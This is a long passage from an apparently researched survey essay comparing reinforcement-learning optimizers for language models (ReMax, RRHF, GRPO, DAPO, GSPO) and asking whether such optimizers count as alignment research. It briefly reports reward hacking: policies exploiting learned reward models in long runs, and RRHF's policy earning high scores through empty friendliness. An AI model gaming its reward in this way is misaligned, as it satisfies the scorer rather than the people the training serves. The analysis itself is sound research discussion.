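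As a tradeoff, ReMax gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a good answer with one bad sentence becomes more or less likely as a whole. It also keeps the reference model for the KL penalty, so it still uses three of PPO's four models.

### What ReMax saved, and how it scored

Dropping the critic frees the 46 percent of GPU memory it had used. In the 2023 version of their paper, Li and colleagues also measured how long it took to train the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 45,000 samples, using four 80-gigabyte GPUs. PPO could run only with "offloading", which moves stored data out of GPU memory.

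| Method | Generating, per step | Updating, per step | Largest batch | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with offloading | 5.1 s | 52.9 s | 120 | 6.0 h |
| ReMax with offloading | 10.6 s | 25.8 s | 160 | 2.8 h |
| ReMax without offloading | 9.3 s | 10.9 s | 104 | 2.4 h |

ReMax takes about twice as long as PPO to generate responses because it writes two where PPO writes one, but it saves much more time by updating only one network. With offloading, a step takes 36.4 seconds with ReMax and 58 with PPO, which makes ReMax about 1.6 times as fast. Larger batches raise the speedup over the whole run to about 2.1 times, and running without offloading, which ReMax can do, raises it to 2.5. The speedup would be smaller if responses were very long and generation took up most of the time.

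ReMax is also easier to set up than PPO. It removes at least four settings that PPO users have to tune, and Li and colleagues count six lines of main code for ReMax and more than thirty for PPO.

The gains in quality are harder to judge. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, PPO and ReMax both reached an average reward of 5.13, up from 0.27 before reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses and preferred ReMax's 63.6 percent of the time. But ReMax's responses to the Anthropic prompts had also become longer, with an average length of 178 against 132 for PPO. Li and colleagues attribute the extra length to bias in the data used to train the reward model. If GPT-4 also favoured longer answers, some of the 63.6 percent reflects length.

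The best-known results came from a different model. Li writes in *Model Card for Mistral-7B-ReMax-v0.1* that he started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which the French company Mistral had already trained to follow instructions. After ReMax training, the model won 94.78 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. It scored 7.739 out of ten on MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to two-part questions. Those questions cover writing, role-play, mathematics, reasoning and coding, so part of the score measures skill.

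Li and colleagues presented these as the best results for an open model of that size, but most of the performance came from the starting model, which had already scored 92.78 percent and 7.516. The gain of two percentage points on AlpacaEval amounts to about 16 of its 805 instructions. The results are also dated, because OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-003 and a test on which a small model wins 95 percent of comparisons leaves little room to measure improvement.

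### How much of the work concerns human preferences

The main experiments with both methods, which use Anthropic's data, pass the test of what the reward measures because the reward models had learned from human preferences. However, neither team designed its reward. Yuan and colleagues downloaded a finished reward model, and Li and colleagues trained theirs with the usual formula. The result therefore applies to these experiments, not to the optimizers that the papers contribute.

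Yuan and colleagues also built a chatbot called Wombat using ChatGPT's scores of responses as the reward, which was one step further removed from human judgment. They argued that these scores would match human preferences better than their reward model did. On a test of 80 questions, Wombat scored 616 points to Alpaca's 567. It lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669, which the team attributed mainly to Wombat's weaker logical reasoning.

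The ReMax paper is mostly about computation. Li and colleagues list simplicity, memory efficiency, computation efficiency and effectiveness as its advantages over PPO. The first three reduce the work or computing resources that training needs, and effectiveness mostly means reaching a high reward, whatever that reward measures. They say ReMax leaves two important questions unanswered: how to infer a reward from human preferences and how to reduce bias in it. However, they suggest that faster training would help researchers find problems in RLHF sooner.

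ReMax can drop the critic because of features of text generation that don't depend on human preferences. All of them would also be present if a program checked arithmetic answers against an answer key.

ReMax's first author, Ziniu Li, later helped to show how little the method depends on preferences. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used ReMax and GRPO to train models that predict numbers token by token. Ordinary training treats digits as unrelated symbols. If the right answer is 100, 101 and 200 each have one wrong digit, although 101 is much closer. The paper instead used the negative squared error as the reward, so 101 gets a reward of −1 and 200 gets −10,000. If the greedy prediction were 104, with a reward of −16, a sampled prediction of 101 would have an advantage of +15.

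Chen and colleagues trained on about 100 prediction tasks with data in tables, and on predicting measurements of computer code. They report that their approach did better than the usual methods for predicting numbers and earlier improvements to token-by-token training. The reward contained no human preferences. A survey based on stated aims would include the original ReMax paper and leave out this later paper, though both use the same optimizer. A careless keyword search might include both, because the later paper's abstract mentions a "misalignment" between training on tokens and predicting numbers.

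RRHF has a closer connection to preferences. People find it easier to say which of two answers they like better than to give each a mark, and the ranking loss needs only that order. The fine-tuning loss also makes sense only if the best response in the collection is worth imitating, which is a reasonable assumption for chatbot replies. When responses are graded against an answer key, all the responses to a hard problem may be wrong. They would then tie for the highest reward, and RRHF would teach the model to imitate one of them unless the developers left that problem out.

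A policy trained with RRHF can act as a reward model, because its scores rank responses. Yuan and colleagues found that it scored the response people had chosen above the rejected one 61.75 percent of the time, compared with 68.49 percent for the dedicated reward model and 46 percent for a model trained with PPO, which is below chance. So RRHF training gave the policy some ability to predict which responses people would prefer, while PPO training did not.

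Even so, Yuan and colleagues present RRHF mainly as a simpler replacement for PPO. They warn that the method could produce an unsafe model if the rewards or ratings are harmful.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The work on number prediction shows that researchers were still using ReMax at the end of 2025. Other evidence is weaker because it consists of citations, which show that researchers remember a method but reveal little about how many train models with it. In June 2025, Alibaba's ROLL Team published *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), which describes a software library for training language models and cites ReMax, alongside GRPO and DAPO, as a method that leaves the critic inactive. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on another way to keep policy updates small, also cites ReMax.

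The model that Li released has attracted less activity. It was last updated in February 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In April 2026, the site showed the number 106 next to it, apparently a download count. This reflects the model's age more than the algorithm's usefulness, since anyone can apply ReMax to a newer model.

*SimPO*, a 2024 paper on learning from preferences, scores responses the same way as RRHF. It uses the average log-probability of a response as its reward, which removes the need for a reference model. The resemblance alone does not establish that one method came from the other. SimPO's loss also encourages the better response to lead by a set margin. Yuan and colleagues left such a margin out of RRHF because the method worked well without one and tuning the margin took time.

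## GRPO and DAPO: methods built for mathematical reasoning

Shao and colleagues subtitled the GRPO paper "Pushing the Limits of Mathematical Reasoning in Open Language Models", and Yu and colleagues subtitled the DAPO paper "An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale". Neither subtitle mentions alignment or human preferences. Like RRHF and ReMax, both methods replace PPO. They differ from those two mainly in their rewards and in the training problems that long chains of reasoning cause.

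### Scoring a response against its group

GRPO stands for "group relative policy optimization". For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and each response receives a reward. The advantage of response *i* is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean is the baseline, and the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around it. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, as in ReMax.

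Take four responses to a mathematics problem, of which one is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some programs compute the standard deviation slightly differently and would get 1.5 and −0.5.)

Because of the division, rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages. The division also gives more weight to rare successes. If only one of sixteen responses is correct, its advantage is about 3.87, but if eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of only 1.

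If all four responses are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all four advantages come out as 0 and the rewards give the policy nothing to learn from. This wastes a lot of computation once a model can solve most of its training problems.

### The clipped objective and the KL term

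Let *w* be the probability that the policy now gives a token, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the response. Each token contributes

min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · D

to the objective, which training tries to raise. The function "clip" replaces *w* with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each response, and then over the responses in the group.

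The first part is PPO's clipping rule. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, raising that probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.12. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops helping at 0.08. The "min" matters when the probability has moved the wrong way. If it has fallen to 0.07 despite a positive advantage, the rule does not clip the gradient that raises it.

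Shao and colleagues updated the policy only once on each batch of responses. The policy had not changed since generating the batch, so *w* was always 1 and clipping had no effect in their experiments. Clipping became important in later work, where developers split each batch and update the policy several times.

The last part is the KL penalty. If π is the policy's probability for the token and ρ is the reference model's, then

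D = ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1

which is zero when the two agree and positive when they don't. For the case of one update per batch, Shao and colleagues derive the size of the push on a token's log-probability as

A + β( ρ/π − 1 )

and they set β to 0.04. Suppose training has made a token ten times as probable as it is in the reference model. Then ρ/π is 0.1, and the penalty subtracts 0.036 from an advantage of, say, 1.73. It can never subtract more than 0.04. But if training has made the token ten times less probable, ρ/π is 10 and the penalty adds 0.36, which cancels more than half of an advantage of −0.58. So this penalty does little to stop a policy from picking up new habits. It does more to keep the policy from abandoning old ones, at least while the policy still produces them now and then.

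### What GRPO added to DeepSeekMath

DeepSeekMath is a seven-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek pretrained it on 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, along with code and ordinary text, and then fine-tuned it on worked solutions. Finally, the team applied GRPO, using about 144,000 questions related to two English-language math tests, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The model generated 64 responses to each question.

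| Test | Language | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | English | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | English | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh | Chinese | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH | Chinese | 84.6% | 88.8% |

GRPO removed nearly a third of the errors on GSM8K and about a tenth of those on MATH. Scores on the two Chinese tests also rose, although the team used only English questions at this stage. Earlier stages had raised the MATH score more than GRPO did. The pretrained model scored 36.2 percent, fine-tuning added about ten points, and GRPO added about five.

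Shao and colleagues then tried to find out what GRPO had changed, and their answer bears on how to classify the method. They sampled many responses to each question and measured how often the most common answer was right and how often at least one answer was right. GRPO raised the first measure but not the second.

Shao and colleagues infer that GRPO brought out correct responses the model could already write, and did not improve its "fundamental capabilities". For example, a model might answer a question ten times before training, giving the correct answer four times, the same wrong answer five times, and a different wrong answer once. If training changes these counts to six, three and one, the most common answer becomes correct, but the model could already produce it before training. Shao and colleagues compare this pattern to a "misalignment problem" that other researchers had found in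 fine-tuned models' reasoning, and they note that methods for aligning models with preferences, including RRHF, had helped there.

That passage is the paper's best support for calling GRPO alignment work, since it describes a model that can do what people want but often doesn't. But it would be a mistake to rely on it heavily.

A model that gets a sum right four times in ten is already trying to solve it, so in Christiano's terms it is incompetent rather than misaligned. Training it to get the sum right more reliably improves its mathematics in the ordinary sense.

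### A learned reward without human preferences

GRPO can work without verifiable rewards, although the two were later usually used together. In the original experiments, the rewards came from a learned reward model. Shao and colleagues trained that model on responses that a rule had labelled for correctness, following Math-Shepherd, which needs no human annotators. The reward was therefore learned, as in RLHF, but not from human preferences.

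A learned model can give graded scores, whereas a rule marks responses only as right or wrong. Shao and colleagues found that GRPO did better than a simpler method that reinforces all correct responses equally and ignores the wrong ones. A version of GRPO that rewards each step of the reasoning did better still.

GRPO has also been used with human preferences. In 2026, *OR Else* used it to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, with a reward model fitted to pairs of responses. Each group contained only two responses. When their rewards differ, the formula gives them advantages of +1 and −1 however large the difference, so only their order matters, much as in RRHF's ranking loss. The experiment was small, and its scores came from the reward model used in training, so it shows that GRPO can learn from preferences but not how much people would like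 the result.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

GRPO owes its popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, according to *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a paper on training models to reason. DeepSeek first built an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. The company skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate example answers because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

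The reward gave equal weight to producing a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

The company measured progress on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The last two figures are well above the human competitors' average.

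Responses grew longer throughout the run, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Some of the gain depended on allowing longer responses. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, after about 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps.

It is less clear how much GRPO contributed to this success. DeepSeek compared it with PPO on the MATH problems, using a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse with one setting at its default value, but came close to GRPO once the team tuned that setting. DeepSeek attributes the results to hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers, and enough computing power. GRPO made the run cheaper and easier to set up, but a well-tuned PPO might have produced similar results.

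The reward also left out things readers care about. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same response, and its output was often hard to read. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, and kept it despite a slight drop in performance because people prefer readable text. In a later stage, the company added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

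### Four repairs to GRPO

DAPO began as an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results. Yu and colleagues used plain GRPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and it scored 30 percent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47 percent for the same model. Yu's team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details, and they looked for problems in their own run. The name DAPO, short for "decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization", refers to two of the four changes they made.

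**Asymmetric clipping.** The policy quickly came to concentrate too much probability on a few tokens. Its responses to some prompts were nearly identical, so comparing the responses in a group provided little training signal. Yu and colleagues traced the problem to the upper clipping limit. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the objective stops rewarding the change. They raised the upper limit to 0.28. If every round pushed a token to its limit, climbing from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 rounds under the old limit and 16 under the new one. They left the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

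DeepSeek seems to have met the same problem. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives ε as 10 for the model's first reinforcement-learning stage, a limit so loose that the ratio could reach 11 before clipping took effect. It says that lower values can hurt performance.

Groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong have advantages of zero, and the all-correct groups become more common as the policy improves. A policy that solves a problem 90 percent of the time gets all sixteen responses right in about 19 percent of groups, and one that solves it 99 percent of the time does so in about 85 percent. This leaves fewer useful prompts in the batch and makes the updates noisier. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. This requires generating more responses, but the policy needed fewer training steps, so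 the run took no longer overall.

DAPO uses a token-level loss, which gives every token in a group of responses equal weight. GRPO averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so a token in a long response counts for less. If a group contains a 100-token response and a 10,000-token response, each token in the short one has a hundred times the weight of a token in the long one. As a result, GRPO training did little to discourage the gibberish and repetition that filled some very long responses, and the model learned too little from good long ones.

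Developers cut off responses that exceed a maximum length. A response cut off before its final answer gets the same reward as a wrong answer, even if its reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues first left these responses out of the training update. They then added a length penalty that is zero up to 16,384 tokens and changes steadily to −1 at 20,480. A correct response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through that range, so it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

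With all four changes, the model scored 50 percent on AIME 2024 after half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run. Yu and colleagues added the changes one after another and recorded the score each time:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving out cut-off responses | 36 |
| + asymmetric clipping | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
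| + dynamic sampling (complete DAPO) | 50 |
| DeepSeek's run, for comparison | 47 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, but it was added last, when the policy was already producing more varied responses, and might have helped less at the start. The token-level loss added only one point, and Yu and colleagues kept it mainly because it made training more stable. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the three-point lead over DeepSeek amounts to about one problem, even with scores averaged over 32 attempts. The twenty-point gain over plain GRPO is much more convincing.

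Yu and colleagues also report that the model developed ways of reasoning that were absent at first, such as stopping to reconsider a step. This may still be consistent with the finding in DeepSeekMath that GRPO only brought out existing abilities. They say that such reflection hardly occurred early in training, so training may have made a rare habit common enough to look new.

### Dropping the KL penalty

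DAPO also drops GRPO's KL penalty, though Yu and colleagues do not count this among their four changes. They write that RLHF aims to "align the model behavior" while staying close to the initial model, and they consider that restriction unnecessary for long reasoning.

That passage describes alignment as a goal of RLHF but not of reasoning training, so someone surveying the field could conclude that DAPO is not alignment research. The KL penalty is also a recognized safeguard, so removing it might look like sacrificing safety for capability.

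The paper's argument for removing the KL penalty is thin. The penalty will restrict a policy that needs to move far, but that doesn't mean it was protecting nothing. Yu and colleagues also didn't measure the effect of removing it. Their step-by-step table has no row for the KL penalty, so it doesn't show how the removal affected the score.

Lambert's point about starting models applies here. Yu and colleagues used a model that had only been through pretraining. It had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so the penalty had no such behavior to preserve. A finished chatbot would have had safety training, which it could lose without the penalty.

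DeepSeek's practice also makes removing the penalty look like less of a break. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it kept the penalty but set β to 0.001, a fortieth of the value in DeepSeekMath. At the earlier value, the penalty fully cancels an advantage of −0.58 once a token has become about 15 times less probable than in the reference model. By the same formula, the lower value raises that threshold to about 580 times. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's movement but put almost no limit on how far it could move from its starting point over 10,400 steps.

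*DeepSeek-R1* gives practical reasons for these choices, none of which concern human values. The policy may move far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and updating the reference balances exploration against stability. The paper adds that PPO's version of the penalty accumulates with each token, which may discourage long responses.

Later papers also treat removing the penalty as a practical choice. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits it to encourage exploration, and *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to use tools on mathematics problems, gives the same reason and credits DAPO. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists the removal first among DAPO's innovations. By contrast, *OR Else* kept a penalty when it ran GRPO on human preferences. The decision seems to depend on the kind of reward and the starting model, so it is better understood as a technical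 convenience than as a rejection of alignment, though it does show how Yu and colleagues saw their own work.

### Stated aims and rewards

Both papers fall outside alignment research if judged by their stated aims. Shao and colleagues set out to improve mathematical reasoning and to use less memory than PPO. Yu and colleagues wanted to make large-scale reinforcement learning reproducible and to publish details that other laboratories had withheld. Neither paper states a goal of making models behave more safely or more in line with people's values.

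Both papers contain traces of alignment research. Besides the remark about misalignment in reasoning, Shao and colleagues discuss learning from unreliable rewards. They note that about 20 percent of the labels in one carefully annotated mathematics dataset are wrong, and they hope for "weak-to-strong" alignment methods, a term from OpenAI research on training strong models with weaker supervisors. Learning from unreliable rewards is an alignment problem, but they leave it for future work. Yu and colleagues support their warning about reward hacking by citing well-known safety papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They use that literature to choose a reward that works and do not try to add to it.

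The rewards also meet Ji and colleagues' definition only if it is read generously. Shao and colleagues used a learned score for correctness, and Yu and colleagues used an answer key and a length penalty. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, calls GRPO "an RLHF method that refines mathematical reasoning", although the rewards in DeepSeekMath contained no human feedback in the usual sense.

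These verdicts apply to the experiments. As for the optimizers, the case for treating GRPO as a neutral tool is stronger than the case for DAPO. GRPO needs only a group of scored responses, and it has already been run on preferences. DAPO's asymmetric clipping would also work with any reward. But its dynamic sampling filters out groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong, and a reward model with fine-grained scores will almost never give every response in a group the same score. The token-level loss and the treatment of overlong responses address problems that matter most when responses run to thousands of tokens. Someone could use DAPO for RLHF, but would benefit less than in mathematical reasoning.

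### GSPO and later methods

The best-documented successor is GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* to address the performance collapses they had seen when training very large models with GRPO. Often the team could not recover the run even by going back to an earlier copy of the model and changing the settings.

They blame GRPO's use of a separate ratio *w* for each token. The ratio is supposed to correct for the fact that a slightly older version of the policy wrote the responses. This correction works when averaged over many samples, but GRPO has only one sample of each token in its context, so the ratio mostly adds noise, which accumulates more in long responses.

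GSPO computes a single ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. For example, a four-token response with a positive advantage might have token ratios of 2, 0.5, 1.25 and 0.8. With ε at 0.2, GRPO leaves out the tokens with ratios of 2 and 1.25 because they exceed the upper limit, and it weights the other two unequally. The four ratios multiply to 1, so GSPO's ratio is also 1, and all four tokens get the same weight. If a response's ratio exceeds the limit, GSPO leaves out the entire response.

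Averaging keeps this ratio very close to 1, so the limits must be tight. Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit at 0.0004 above 1, which still allows the probability of a whole 1,000-token response to rise by about half. GSPO left out roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet the model improved faster on mathematics and programming tests.

The benefit is greatest for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their internal components (experts) for each token. In one such model, about 10 percent of the experts used for a given response changed after a single update, which made the token ratios change sharply. To train it with GRPO, the team had to record which experts the old policy had used and make the new policy use the same ones. GSPO made this unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues credit GSPO with contributing to the improvements in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, so the method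 has been used in released models as well as experiments. They leave the KL penalty out of their formulas "for brevity", so it is unclear whether they trained with it.

Other researchers doubt their explanation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared training the same kind of Qwen3 model with and without GSPO's ratio as a weight, clipping whole responses in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so the clipping may account for GSPO's success and the corrected ratio may contribute little.

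Several papers from 2026 propose methods that fall between the two. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* combines token ratios with whole-response ratios, because GSPO cannot distinguish between the tokens of a response. *HISPO* divides a response into segments. *Learning from Hard Prompts* builds on DAPO's dynamic sampling and gives difficult prompts more weight. All three change the optimizer, and none depends on a new account of what people want from a model.

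Researchers have also used these methods outside mathematics. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO for every stage of reinforcement learning in a system that writes programs, tests them and fixes the errors. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO throughout its training of agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, because it found token-level ratios too unstable over long sequences.

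## Whether a better optimizer for RLHF is itself alignment research

The optimizers that now train programming agents began as replacements for PPO, which became the standard optimizer for language models through RLHF. Their ancestry gives a surveyor a simple reason to count them as alignment research. The argument has three premises:

- RLHF is alignment research.
- RRHF, ReMax, GRPO and DAPO improve the optimizer that RLHF uses.
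- Improving a tool of alignment research is itself alignment research.

### The argument from descent

Researchers disagree about whether RLHF is itself alignment research. It fits the post-training sense of alignment easily and the intent sense fairly well, but many doubt that it would keep a much more capable system safe. Arb Research lists eight critiques of this kind of training. One is subtitled "Why the Gap Always Wins", and the title of another is a question about whether preference optimization optimizes for preferences. If the critics are right, a better optimizer doesn't count as alignment research merely because it improves RLHF, so the rest of the argument matters only to a surveyor who counts RLHF.

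The case that these methods improve RLHF's optimizer is stronger for some than for others. ReMax and RRHF both roughly matched PPO on human preferences with less compute. Shao and colleagues never used GRPO to train a model on human preferences, though the small experiment in *OR Else* shows that the method can work with them. The case is weakest for DAPO, since most of its changes suit long reasoning with right-or-wrong rewards.

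The claim about tools is the weakest part of the argument because it would count far too much work as alignment research. The 2017 paper that introduced PPO, which was about simulated robots and Atari games, would qualify because PPO improved on earlier reinforcement-learning algorithms and was later used in RLHF. Designing a GPU with more memory would also qualify, since it would have let the ReMax team run PPO without offloading. So would improving gradient descent, the procedure by which nearly all neural networks learn. A faster version would speed up RLHF, but it would also speed up training a model to predict which advertisements people click.

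A tool could count as alignment research in proportion to how much it helps alignment, but someone compiling a list would still have to include its paper or leave it out. Suppose a laboratory spends 100 GPU-days on reinforcement learning, 10 of them on human preferences and 90 on mathematics and code. An optimizer that halves the compute needed saves 5 GPU-days of preference training and 45 of training on mathematics and code, so the paper that introduced it would be one-tenth alignment research. That fraction would also differ between laboratories and change from year to year.

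The case for tools is stronger when cost keeps people from doing alignment work. A university group that cannot afford PPO may be able to afford ReMax, and could then study how RLHF fails. A company in a hurry is less likely to skip preference training if it takes only an afternoon. These are good reasons to think that cheaper optimizers help alignment research, but making a tool that alignment researchers use is not itself alignment research.

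### Tools designed for alignment

But many people would count a microscope built specifically to find tumour cells as cancer research. The argument from descent can likewise count only tools that their inventors designed for alignment. This rule excludes PPO, GPUs and gradient descent, and it includes some of the four papers but not others.

| Method | What the authors designed it for | What would survive if the paper had no human preferences in it | Does it pass? |
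|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Fitting a model to ranked responses | The ranking loss, but with less reason to use it | Yes |
| ReMax | Making RLHF cheaper and simpler | The algorithm, the proofs and the memory savings | Yes, on purpose alone |
| GRPO | Improving mathematical reasoning with less memory than PPO | Everything, since the original rewards measured correctness | No |
| DAPO | Reproducing large-scale reasoning training | Everything | No |

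RRHF passes comfortably, since both parts of its loss suit ranked conversation better than graded mathematics.

ReMax is harder to classify. It was designed for RLHF, but the features of text generation that it exploits have nothing to do with human values. It therefore counts as "designed for alignment" if the phrase describes what the team was trying to improve, but not if some feature of the tool has to serve alignment in particular.

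GRPO has some claim to being alignment research because its comparisons within a group suit reward models trained on comparisons. But Shao and colleagues built it for mathematics, and Yu and colleagues explicitly contrasted DAPO's purpose with that of RLHF.

One objection is that this rule separates nearly identical methods. ReMax and GRPO both drop the critic and take their baseline from the policy's own responses. It seems odd for one to be alignment research and the other not, and a team could change its paper's classification by choosing a different dataset and title.

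Classifying optimizers by the purpose they were developed for puts ReMax and GRPO in different categories, even though the two are similar. That is acceptable in a survey of what Chinese laboratories were trying to do, because ReMax was developed for RLHF and GRPO for mathematics. The rule is much less useful for finding out which papers made models better aligned, since anyone can use either optimizer with a different reward.

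### Using GRPO for safety

A second argument for inclusion is based on use. If an optimizer makes a model safer when the reward measures safety, perhaps it belongs to alignment research whatever its inventors intended. DeepSeek provided the most prominent example when it trained DeepSeek-R1 with its own method.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes four stages of training after pretraining. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then applied GRPO with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language. Next, it collected about 800,000 good responses, roughly a quarter of them on subjects such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on those. The final stage used GRPO again, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correctness.

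Two learned reward models supplied the new rewards. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, in which another DeepSeek model had chosen the better response. It scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning before it. The harmlessness model was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. It scored the whole response, including the reasoning, because harmful material could appear there too.

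The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Scores rose by about 25 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17 on ArenaHard, two tests in which a language model judges which response is better, while scores in mathematics and coding changed little. The judge's preferences are weak evidence of harmlessness, and DeepSeek did not run the stage with a different optimizer to see whether GRPO mattered.

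*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, March 2025) describes a smaller project that aimed at safety from the start. The team, at HydroX AI, shared no authors with ReMax. They used GRPO to train three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They collected 7,000 prompts, with responses rated for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability (whether someone could act on the answer) and safety, and trained a small reward model to predict the four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward was the unweighted average of the four predicted ratings. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and the team used no KL penalty.

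| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | Average of all four before | Average of all four after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.655 | 0.756 |
| 14 billion | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.705 | 0.787 |

At every model size, safety improved more than any other rating. One prompt asked the model to imagine being a secret agent who has to get past a facial-recognition system. The original seven-billion-parameter model described several methods of attack, while the trained one declined and offered to discuss security in general.

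The scores deserve some caution because the same reward model was used to train the policies and grade the results, so some of the gain could be reward hacking. The averages for the smallest model also don't match the individual ratings, which average 0.51 before training and 0.65 after. More reassuringly, three annotators who compared responses to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them preferred the trained seven-billion-parameter model in 72 percent of cases and the original in 10 percent. But 100 prompts is a small sample, and the preference could partly reflect the trained model's politer style.

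The study is even weaker evidence about GRPO. In the abstract, Li and colleagues at HydroX promise a comparison with PPO, but they later explain that they lacked the resources for a full one. They suspect that PPO would eventually have reached a similar reward with the same reward model. If so, the data and the reward model made the policy safer, and GRPO reduced the resources needed to train it.

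They did test one part of the reward by training the smallest model with a reward model that produced a single combined score. The trained model's safety rating reached 0.72, but its meaningfulness fell by 0.02 and it refused somewhat more than it needed to. Both runs used the same optimizer, so the slight difference in behaviour came from the design of the reward.

The HydroX paper is alignment research by almost any definition, but that doesn't make *DeepSeekMath*, published a year earlier, alignment research as well. Nothing in *DeepSeekMath* changed when the HydroX paper appeared in March 2025, and a rule that reclassified it then would make the status of every optimizer paper depend on what other people did later. PPO would also qualify because InstructGPT used it, which is the same problem the argument from descent has.

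An optimizer's uses also support more than one classification. Developers have applied GRPO and its successors to mathematics, programming and agents far more visibly than to safety. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) presents DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning framework as one of the technical advances that brought the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5. If safety applications make *DeepSeekMath* alignment research, these more numerous applications make it capability research. Someone could also use the same optimizer to train a model to deceive people, but that would not make *DeepSeekMath* research on deception.

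So a survey should count the later paper as alignment research without reclassifying the earlier one. It could still list GRPO separately, among the tools that alignment researchers use, without inflating the count of alignment papers.

### The argument from neutrality

People who want to exclude optimizers altogether argue that an optimizer is neutral about what it optimizes, and that the hard part of alignment is deciding what to reward. The HydroX reward shows what they mean. Suppose the policy answers a dangerous request in two ways, and the reward model gives these ratings:

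| Response | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability | Safety | Plain average | Average with safety counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.675 | 0.74 |
| Gives clear instructions | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GRPO makes the dangerous response more probable with the plain average, but makes the refusal more probable if safety counts twice. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 either way, and only the reward weights determine which response gets which. The HydroX team admits that its equal weights were "somewhat arbitrary", yet much of the ethical judgment in the training run lies in choosing those weights.

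A better optimizer can produce worse results when the reward is flawed, as when RRHF's policy learned to earn high scores from its reward model with empty friendliness.

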